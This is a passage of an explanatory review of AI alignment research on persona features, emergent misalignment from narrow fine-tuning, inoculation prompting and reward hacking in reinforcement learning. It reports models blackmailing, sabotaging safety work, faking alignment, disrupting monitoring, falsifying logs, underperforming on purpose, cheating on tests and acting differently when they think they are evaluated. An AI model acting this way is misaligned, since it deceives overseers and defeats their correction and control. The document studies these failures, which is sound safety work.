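In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the training text behind these features. They found similar features in four smaller open models, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. Fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces ranked near the top.

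They then fine-tuned models on the documents, and this mostly failed to produce coherent misconduct. The highest rate was 4.6% of answers, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning worked better on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote, inspired by the same documents. This raised the misconduct rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B to 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents raised it only to 4.0%.

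So the villainous content mattered mainly when it appeared as an assistant's answers, or perhaps in an AI's phrasing, since the experiment can't separate the two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one. That would explain why a model can be trained on thousands of novels about murderers and still be a polite assistant. Showing that these documents created the features would require pretraining the model again without them. Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to do that, and they don't know whether the four models were trained on these particular documents.

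### How early the directions form

Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler method in 2025. A persona vector is the direction for a trait such as cruelty, and researchers compute it by subtraction:

persona vector = average activity during answers that show the trait − average activity during answers that show its opposite.

If a model's activity were just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) during cruel answers and (1, 2) during harmless ones, the cruelty vector would be the difference between the averages, (2, −1). Adding this vector to the model's activity makes its answers crueller, and subtracting it makes them kinder. Marks and colleagues point out that the same vectors are involved whether a prompt or fine-tuning has changed the model's character. This fits their view that both methods select among characters the model can already play.

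In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers used prompts that described a man called Alex, who might intend to cause harm, and had the model continue with what he would do if he found his neighbour's wallet. They used another model to check that the continuations were coherent and showed the trait.

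The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the assistant after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The traits developed at different speeds. The vector for evil reached full strength very early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation), so the directions changed a good deal during pretraining. Any model that can continue a crime novel also needs some way to represent evil, so finding a vector for evil doesn't show that the model leans towards being evil itself.

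Weakening an existing trait can also be a large change. In Olmo 3, preference training did the most to weaken the effect of the vectors for evil and sycophancy. In the Swiss model Apertus, vectors for evil taken from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked where the Assistant stands among the other characters a model can play. They had three open models, of 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and hermit. For each role they collected 1,200 answers, kept those that stayed in the role, and averaged the activity. They did the same for the models' normal answers. The Assistant Axis is then

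average activity of the default Assistant − average activity across the other roles.

This direction is nearly the same as the main way the roles differ. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie near the Assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and bards lie near the other. When Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B was prompted to be an economist, the unsteered model explained that it was a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it said that it was born in São Paulo.

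To test whether base models also have the axis, Lu and colleagues took the direction from two post-trained models and added it to the activity of their base versions. They then had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose, and the characters became friendlier and more helpful. This suggests that the Assistant is built largely from helpful human professionals and that post-training adds the idea of being an AI.

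However, Lu and colleagues computed the axis in the post-trained models. The test shows that the direction is already meaningful in base models, but not that a base model would tend toward it without steering. For Gemma, they also fed the post-trained model's role-playing answers to the base model and found that characters differed along nearly the same main directions, so both models organise characters in much the same way.

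Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. In simulated conversations about programming or writing, the models' activity stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis, but it drifted away when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's talk of leaving the world behind.

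A floor on activity along the axis could prevent much of this. If the floor is 5 and the activity falls to 2, the method adds 3. If the activity is above 5, the method changes nothing. On prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character, the floor cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in two models without lowering their scores on ability tests.

This is evidence for part of the depth claim, because a conversation moved the models away from their trained character without any retraining. Lu and colleagues didn't test frontier models or reasoning models, which may be harder to move away from it.

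### Whether anything acts behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the network with aims. If it is, making an AI safe mostly means giving the Assistant good aims. On the shoggoth view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them, so it could stop playing it in an unusual situation. On what they call the operating-system view, the network runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and only the Assistant has aims.

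They also describe an intermediate case in which post-training builds a router, a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, from a character who knows about events up to 2025 to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. The switch would mislead users although neither character lies, and a safety test that looks for a dishonest character might miss it.

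Some observations count against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued with the formatting code of a notebook file, much as a base model might. A network with strong aims of its own would presumably show signs of them outside the Assistant's turns, but usually there are none.

Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered two tasks: a simple dice problem if a coin landed heads, and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model gave heads an 88% chance and tails 1%. Across 50 such messages, the post-trained model favoured the task that Claude prefers, while its base model usually put the chances near 50%.

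So post-training had changed what the model predicted about a coin in someone else's hand, and the model was no longer just predicting text. On the shoggoth view, one could conclude that the network itself has preferences. On the operating-system view, one could reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The experiment is consistent with both views, but the preferences it revealed were the Assistant's familiar ones, not those of a hidden agent.

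In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside Gemma 3 27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, used its choices to score each task, and found a direction in its activity that predicted the scores. Adding this direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's could move the chance of the model choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%.

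They then told the model to play an evil character, whose preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). The direction they had found with the Assistant still partly predicted the evil character's preferences (a correlation of 0.24). Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones along this direction when the model played the Assistant, and lower when it played the evil character. The direction also controlled the choices of the other characters they tested.

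The characters therefore seem to share some mechanism for representing an option as good, but differ in which options they represent that way. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that persisted whichever character the model was playing. One might expect such a preference if a single agent were playing all the characters. But the test could have missed an agent that acted only in rare circumstances or whose aims had no bearing on these tasks.

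Marks and colleagues give a general reason to expect the character to account for most of an assistant's aims. A pretrained network already contains flexible machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, so training will tend to adapt it, just as evolution adapted one kind of forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. They also warn that the internal evidence may make their theory look stronger than it is. If features from pretraining are easier to interpret than features that post-training builds from scratch, researchers will mostly find the ones from pretraining. They compare this to the streetlight effect, where someone looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

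Reinforcement learning is a more serious worry because it can create goal-directed behaviour without human characters to adapt, as it did in systems that learned chess and Go from rewards alone. Anthropic is unsure whether the account will still hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training. Marks and colleagues had the impression that it did not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially, but post-training has kept growing since then.

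Heavy reinforcement learning might also distort the Assistant without creating a second agent. If training rewards misleading omissions, the character could come to regard them as honest. After enough such changes, the Assistant might not resemble anyone in the pretraining text, and knowledge of human characters would no longer be much help in predicting what it will do.

### Possible motives and their odds

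This evidence is hard to reconcile with the independence claim, that pretraining leaves motivation open. A base model can already simulate characters with many different motives, and it assigns some a higher probability than others. For example, it predicts that an AI with a secret goal probably wants to make paperclips, and that someone who introduces himself with "My job is to" probably isn't a ghost.

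Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an actress who can imitate drunks isn't drunk. The steering experiments partly answer this objection, because the feature that responds to villains in books also changes how the assistant treats its users. The model's knowledge of villains can therefore drive its behavior. They can't show whether the result is a real motive or a very consistent performance. An assistant with access to a company's servers could do the same damage either way, although a performance might end more easily when the situation changes.

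But pretraining alone doesn't determine which character users interact with. A few thousand examples of bad advice were enough to bring out a villain persona in GPT-4o, and Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model give in to users on different stories although they share a base model. Post-training also gives the Assistant traits that the base model lacks. According to earlier work cited in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), some post-trained models can recognise their own writing, which base models can't do.

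## Small supervised fine-tuning runs that change beliefs and character

Developers usually judge a fine-tuning run by whether the model learned what the examples show. To find out what else a model learns, researchers train it on a narrow set of examples and test it on topics the examples don't cover. Because almost any fine-tuning changes a model a little, they often train a second copy on a nearly identical set that lacks the feature they suspect of causing the wider changes.

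Small supervised fine-tuning runs can change what a model takes to be true as well as how it behaves, which would not happen if pretraining supplied all the understanding and post-training only the values. Their effects can also spread beyond the training examples, so that training on programming changes how a model treats people, even though the two have no obvious connection.

### Acting on a description

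Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and gave each a task, such as answering in German (Pangolin) or giving a country's international calling code (Aardvark). They fine-tuned base models on statements about the chatbots, without examples of anyone doing these tasks, and then asked the models to answer questions as Pangolin or Aardvark would. The prompts named the chatbot but not its task, and the models had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

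After fine-tuning on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before, and the difference may be noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Larger models did better. Even the smallest could learn to recite the descriptions, so the models' main difficulty was acting on them.

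GPT-3 already knew German from pretraining. The fine-tuning added a fact about who speaks German, and the model could then act on that fact. The training was text prediction on short documents, which makes it closer to a tiny mid-training stage than to the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations. But the model still gained some understanding after pretraining.

"Belief" is a loose word for what the model gained. Berglund and colleagues found that training a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" doesn't make it more likely to supply his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called", though a person who believed the first sentence could easily complete the second. The models handled conflicting sources more sensibly. When two invented news sources disagreed about what various chatbots do, and one source matched the other training data 75% of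 the time, the model followed that source on new chatbots 92% of the time.

A fact of this kind can also change what a model learns from rewards. Berglund and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for film reviews in a prompt that mentioned Pangolin but not German. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more for being in German. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A control model fine-tuned without those descriptions never learned to write in German and ended up with about a tenth of the reward.

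The descriptions had made the model likely enough to answer in German that it did so during training and was rewarded. Afterwards it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so a trait described for one chatbot had become a general habit.

According to Marks and colleagues, Hua and colleagues obtained a similar effect in 2025 with statements about the model itself. They trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when someone told it that it was being evaluated, or when it could infer this. Type hints are harmless, but a model could presumably learn a worse habit the same way and use it only when it thinks nobody is testing it.

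### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned assistants on a kind of skill, answering simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model from Alibaba, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested, for example as teaching material.

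Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on newer models with Betley's secure and insecure datasets. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean better conduct:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
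| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The effect is large in all four models. But secure code, the control, also lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, about a third as much as insecure code did, so the security holes don't account for all of the fall.

Training on insecure code changed the models' conduct, but none of the four showed a detectable loss of accuracy on 228 questions from 57 subjects. The depth claim needs this kind of comparison, but the training didn't test conduct and knowledge equally. The examples repeatedly showed an assistant betraying its users, but never showed it getting a history question wrong. To find out whether knowledge is any harder to change, someone would have to train a model on a similar amount of false history.

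Costa and Vicente found damage to a different skill, role-playing. They had each of four models play 100 characters and answer a morality questionnaire in each role, with ratings from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. All four models also became less consistent when they answered the same question in the same role again. GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table 300 times without a mistake, so the damage wasn't a general failure to follow instructions.

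On the persona selection account, training on insecure code makes the Assistant more like some darker character but need not change the other characters the model can play. Costa and Vicente argue that the training also makes all of those characters cruder. Their evidence from inside Qwen3 supports this, because after the training its activity varied along fewer directions from one character to another. Training on secure code caused a good part of the same loss of consistency, though, so some of that loss is probably an ordinary effect of narrow training. Still, a single set of programming exercises changed how the models wrote code, how they talked about people and how well they could play a character.

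### The same answer in a different context

The villain features in GPT-4o help explain how narrow training changes a model's character, but they don't explain why the change depends on whether the user asked for insecure code. Developers can make use of this dependence through inoculation prompting. They train the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

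In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. They trained another copy on the same solutions, but put "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem. When tested without that instruction, this copy answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

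Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. With the loss −log p, training pushes up the score of the token in the example in proportion to

1 − p,

where p is the probability that the model already gave that token. Suppose the model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.1% after an English question. The push is then 0.999. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The example has little left to teach the model about Spanish, while the capitals are as surprising as ever.

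The persona account gives the same prediction for insecure code, since writing it on request is little evidence of bad character.

In Tan's experiments, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misconduct that insecure code had caused, but the models still wrote insecure code. An instruction describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also worked. An almost identical instruction that didn't mention errors did not work, so the meaning of the added text matters.

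The method can work even if the developer doesn't know which examples are bad. In one test, the training data had 6,000 insecure examples with a trigger phrase and 6,000 secure ones without it, and the resulting model misbehaved when the phrase appeared. Training prompts that included an instruction about misbehaving in response to "an unusual token" largely prevented this, even though the instruction didn't identify the phrase.

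What a model learns in one fine-tuning run can serve as the inoculation in the next. Tan and colleagues used examples to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the instruction "You are Bob". This inoculated the model about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish, although a matching test with Alice, who writes in capitals, was less successful. What a model has learned about a character can therefore affect which habits it picks up from later training, much as the descriptions of Pangolin affected what Berglund's model learned from rewards.

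One result is hard to explain by malice. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this too caused some broad misconduct, while training on popular tastes did not. The evil-assistant instruction reduced the effect, and they propose that the model somehow perceives bad intent in the answers. Perhaps people who say they have such tastes online are often joking or trying to annoy someone, but the experiment doesn't test this.

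Inoculated models still misbehaved very occasionally, and a short instruction about writing code could bring back the broad misconduct without requesting it. Inoculation may have taught the models to misbehave only under certain conditions, rather than preventing them from learning the behaviour.

### Advice, stories and a constitution

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's conduct in situations very different from the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that the man about to wipe it is having an affair, and it can blackmail him to save itself. In others, the AI can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

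The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaves well. This helped only a little until the researchers used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values. They then tried something quite different, a set of conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice:

| Training examples | Size | Rate of misconduct in the dilemmas |
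|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Claude had first rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, advice reduced the rate only to 19%. Moving the dilemma from the AI to the user therefore did very little by itself, and most of the benefit came from better answers. Kutasov and colleagues think these answers helped because they taught Claude why some actions are better than others.

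The two kinds of training also differed on tests less like the training data. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on the similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which the blackmail score alone would not have shown.

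Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly or setting a boundary.

Their explanation is that Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so in situations it didn't cover, such as managing a company's email, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If it is right, pretraining had already shaped the model's motivation, and post-training had masked the effects only in familiar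 settings.

After training on the documents, models also stated different beliefs when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so a model can learn a detailed description of Claude without fully treating it as a description of itself.

In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI found little consistent benefit in its chat and agentic tests. One reason may be that Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the harmless behaviour that the documents encouraged, while OpenAI's did not.

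### Why good conduct often stays narrow

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report the best of many datasets, and their less successful ones illustrate Lindsey's complaint. Training on thirty million tokens of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Lindsey is also concerned with harder cases, including AI systems that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have solved such problems, and they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat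 if its training rewarded cheating.

On the persona account, good conduct might spread less easily than bad because good answers in a chat fit an assistant that is decent only in chat as well as one that is decent everywhere. Unrequested security holes are hard to reconcile with a decent assistant of any kind. Answers that include reasons may help good conduct spread because fewer of the wrong characters would give them. No experiment has tested this account of the difference directly, and it would not explain the recorder solos very well.

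Short runs can produce broad improvements if someone searches hard enough for the right data and method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also improved conduct on a benchmark the agents had not used in their search, in audits with longer conversations, and in larger models. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress because these failures already had public benchmarks, and it is harder to search for a remedy when nobody has noticed the problem yet.

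Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini post-trained only with SFT, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in the fictional scenario. Deleting the examples that displayed a trait often failed to remove it. Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but removing the prompts from the training data did not. Presumably the rest of the data still carried the traits, and the new answers counteracted them.

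A small dataset can therefore change a model's beliefs, skills and dispositions together, and its size does not reliably predict how far the changes will spread. Training on three million tokens of advice improved Claude's conduct in the dilemmas as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples written to resemble the dilemmas.

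## Reinforcement learning on tasks and what it does to aims

Reinforcement learning on tasks can strengthen tendencies that look a lot like aims, as well as skills, because the reward strengthens whatever led to a success. This can happen even though the checker scores only results and nobody scores the model's values.

### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose a developer gives a model a buggy program and a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. The model makes eight attempts. In two, it fixes the bug. In a third, it leaves the bug in place and writes code that recognises the inputs in the test file and returns the expected outputs. The other five attempts fail the tests. In one of those attempts, the model admits that it couldn't find the bug, and in the other four it reports that the program now works.

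The checker gives 1 point to each of the three attempts that pass and 0 to the other five. A common method then subtracts the group's average score, 3/8 or 0.375, from each attempt's score. That leaves +0.625 for a passing attempt and −0.375 for a failing one. Training makes every token in the passing attempts more likely and every token in the failing ones less likely, weighted by those numbers.

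The attempt that cheated gets the same +0.625 as the two real repairs. The honest admission gets the same −0.375 as the four false reports, so the scoring does not favor telling the truth about a failure. These weights also apply to the reasoning the model wrote in each attempt. If it noted before cheating that the tests use only three inputs, that thought becomes more likely too.

When several attempts share a habit, their weights on it add up. Suppose the model read the test file in all three passing attempts and in one failing one. The total weight on reading the test file is 3 × 0.625 − 0.375, or 1.5. Even if the model used the file in two of the passing attempts only to understand what the program should do, training still strengthens the habit of finding out how the work will be scored. Training also strengthens persistence in this way if the model succeeded when it kept going after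 its first repair failed.

Over a whole training run, reinforcement learning most strengthens the habits that work on many problems. Suppose a model can honestly solve 10 out of 100 coding problems, each with a different fix, while one trick, such as ending the program before the tests run, passes all 100. Training then rewards the trick on 100 problems and each fix on only one.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested models in four small environments with loopholes. The models learned to behave safely only in situations that resembled a test, to claim that wrong answers were right, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could edit. Their ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved, so a developer who watched only that would have missed these tricks. The tricks carried over to other tasks in limited ways. Other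 models also learned them through supervised fine-tuning on the first model's answers, but in several cases the tricks lasted longer in models that had learned them from rewards.

A model that repeats the same trick whenever it sees a test file has only a habit. Its behaviour starts to look like an aim when it pursues the score by different means in different situations, and changes course when it learns that something else earns the reward. Researchers call this broader tendency reward-seeking. A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, for instance by marking every difficult test to be skipped. A reward-seeking model can also behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

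### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether learning to cheat changes a model in other ways. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, where it was possible to cheat on the tests. They told the models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents that the models trained on beforehand.

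Around the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the training tasks. They tried to sabotage safety work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned. They had not done this after training only on the documents describing the cheats, but began to when they were rewarded for using them.

Two of the three remedies that worked were preventing the cheating and doing safety training with human feedback on a wide range of situations. The variety probably matters, since Kutasov and colleagues blamed some of Claude's misconduct as an agent on safety training that was almost entirely chat.

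The third remedy, inoculation prompting, reveals the most about the cause. The training prompt permits or requests the cheating. The model still cheats and earns its reward, but it misbehaves less in other situations. So the wider misconduct can't come from the rewards alone. It depends on what the cheating implies about the assistant, as the persona account predicts.

### A mixed result with open models

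Anthropic hasn't released Claude's parameters or its training environments, so nobody outside the company could check the result directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

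In one version, the models trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described three cheats. After a short round of instruction training, they practised on competition programming problems where all three cheats worked. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, and neither OpenAI model did. These are the rates of misconduct in the four Olmo runs:

| Run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
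|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages are fairly low, and the highest ones come mostly from a single test. In the first run of the smaller Olmo, framing a colleague contributed almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The larger Olmo misbehaved significantly more than a control model that had the same training with the cheats disabled. The evidence for the smaller Olmo is weaker because its control also drifted slightly towards misconduct.

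In another version, the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them. All four still learned to cheat under most training settings, but the highest average rate of misconduct was only 6.4%, and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed. When Golechha and colleagues mistakenly combined the documents with this prompt, gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat and its misconduct went down.

Some of the difference from Anthropic's results may come from the scoring. Golechha and colleagues counted only answers with clear ill intent, because the original criteria had treated gibberish and confusion from smaller models as misconduct. Inoculation prompting also had a less clear benefit in their experiments. In one set of runs, the models trained with it had the highest rates of framing colleagues and disrupting monitoring.

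The documents increased misconduct in the larger Olmo and in gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning, an effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in Claude. So even in an experiment about rewards, part of the change in conduct came from training the models to predict text.

The documents mostly taught the models about cheating without inclining them to do it. When Golechha and colleagues asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned the three cheats in 25 to 30% of their answers, compared with 0 to 7% for models that hadn't trained on the documents. But on programming problems with no hint about cheating, they almost never cheated until reinforcement learning rewarded it. This only partly fits the two-stage picture, in which text supplies the knowledge and rewards supply the motive. Rewards can strengthen a cheat only if the model sometimes tries it,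 and the documents made that possible, so they contributed to the tendency as well.

### Cheating without wider misconduct

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to cheat using only reinforcement learning, without documents about cheating. The tasks, mostly in software engineering, called for many different cheats, so memorising one or two was not enough. Both models came to cheat frequently, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat.

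Yet both models scored close to zero on the six misconduct tests from Anthropic's study, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training too. Warning the models in the training prompts that cheating was evil didn't produce wider misconduct either. Both models did develop emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they weren't immune to it.

The cheating spread unevenly to new tasks. The trained models often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with, even when exploring the environment would have revealed how to get the reward. This suggests they had learned many techniques and some readiness to use them, but little general drive to get rewards by any means.

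Several things could explain the difference from Anthropic's results. Documents or prompts that describe cheating may lead a model to associate it with a bad character, while a model that discovers the same tricks on its own may treat them as part of the task. Extensive earlier post-training may also give a model a more stable character. That would fit the low rates in gpt-oss and Kimi, which had such training, and the higher rates in the Olmo models, which had not, but these models differ in many other ways. Failed attempts to produce misalignment are also less likely to be published, so the link between cheating and wider misconduct may look more reliable than it is.

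### OpenAI's o3 before its safety training

The researchers in these experiments deliberately made cheating easy. In March 2026, OpenAI described a real training run, part of the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training, so no one was trying to shape the model's values.

As the run went on, the model reasoned more about how its answers would be judged. OpenAI calls this metagaming, borrowing the term for using knowledge from outside a game to choose a move within it. In one test, the model privately filled in a survey that would determine what it could do in a later deployment, and then had to give a copy to a safety board. It considered lying to the board, then raised the possibility that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two versions.

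On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming, or reasoning about grading and oversight in general, increased on both kinds of test. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise in metagaming, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

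The model often misbehaved in the alignment tests, but in the survey test it did so about as often at the start of the run as at the end. OpenAI found no sign of a villainous character like the "bad boy persona", and no misconduct on two of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Successful cheating during training also remained very rare. A model can learn to think about its graders without learning to cheat, because knowing how work will be scored also helps those who do it honestly. A student who studies past exam papers, for example, gets better marks without cheating. So a developer who closes every loophole may still end up with a model that thinks a great deal about its graders.

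OpenAI also compared the end of this run with the released o3, which had been through safety training:

| Test | Metagaming, end of run | Metagaming, released o3 | Misconduct, end of run | Misconduct, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Later training almost eliminated the falsified logs, but deliberate underperformance became more common. On a third test, an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Even the drop in falsified logs is hard to interpret, because OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to keep accurate logs for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

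### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can take its grader into account without writing about it, or write about it and then act differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, therefore tested behaviour. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its actions changed.

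Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because some models treated the statement as a trap and sided with the user, expecting the real graders to reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company style guides, that described what different authorities want. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, because the trained models might have simply copied that behavior.

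Changing one belief at a time gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that its grader likes double quotation marks in code may start to use them to please the grader, or it may infer that users like them too. So Højmark and colleagues set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

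gap = rate of double quotation marks in the first copy − rate in the second copy.

If the first copy uses double marks 70% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points, which means the model sides with the grader. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. For the o3 results on style, Højmark and colleagues calculated the gap in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

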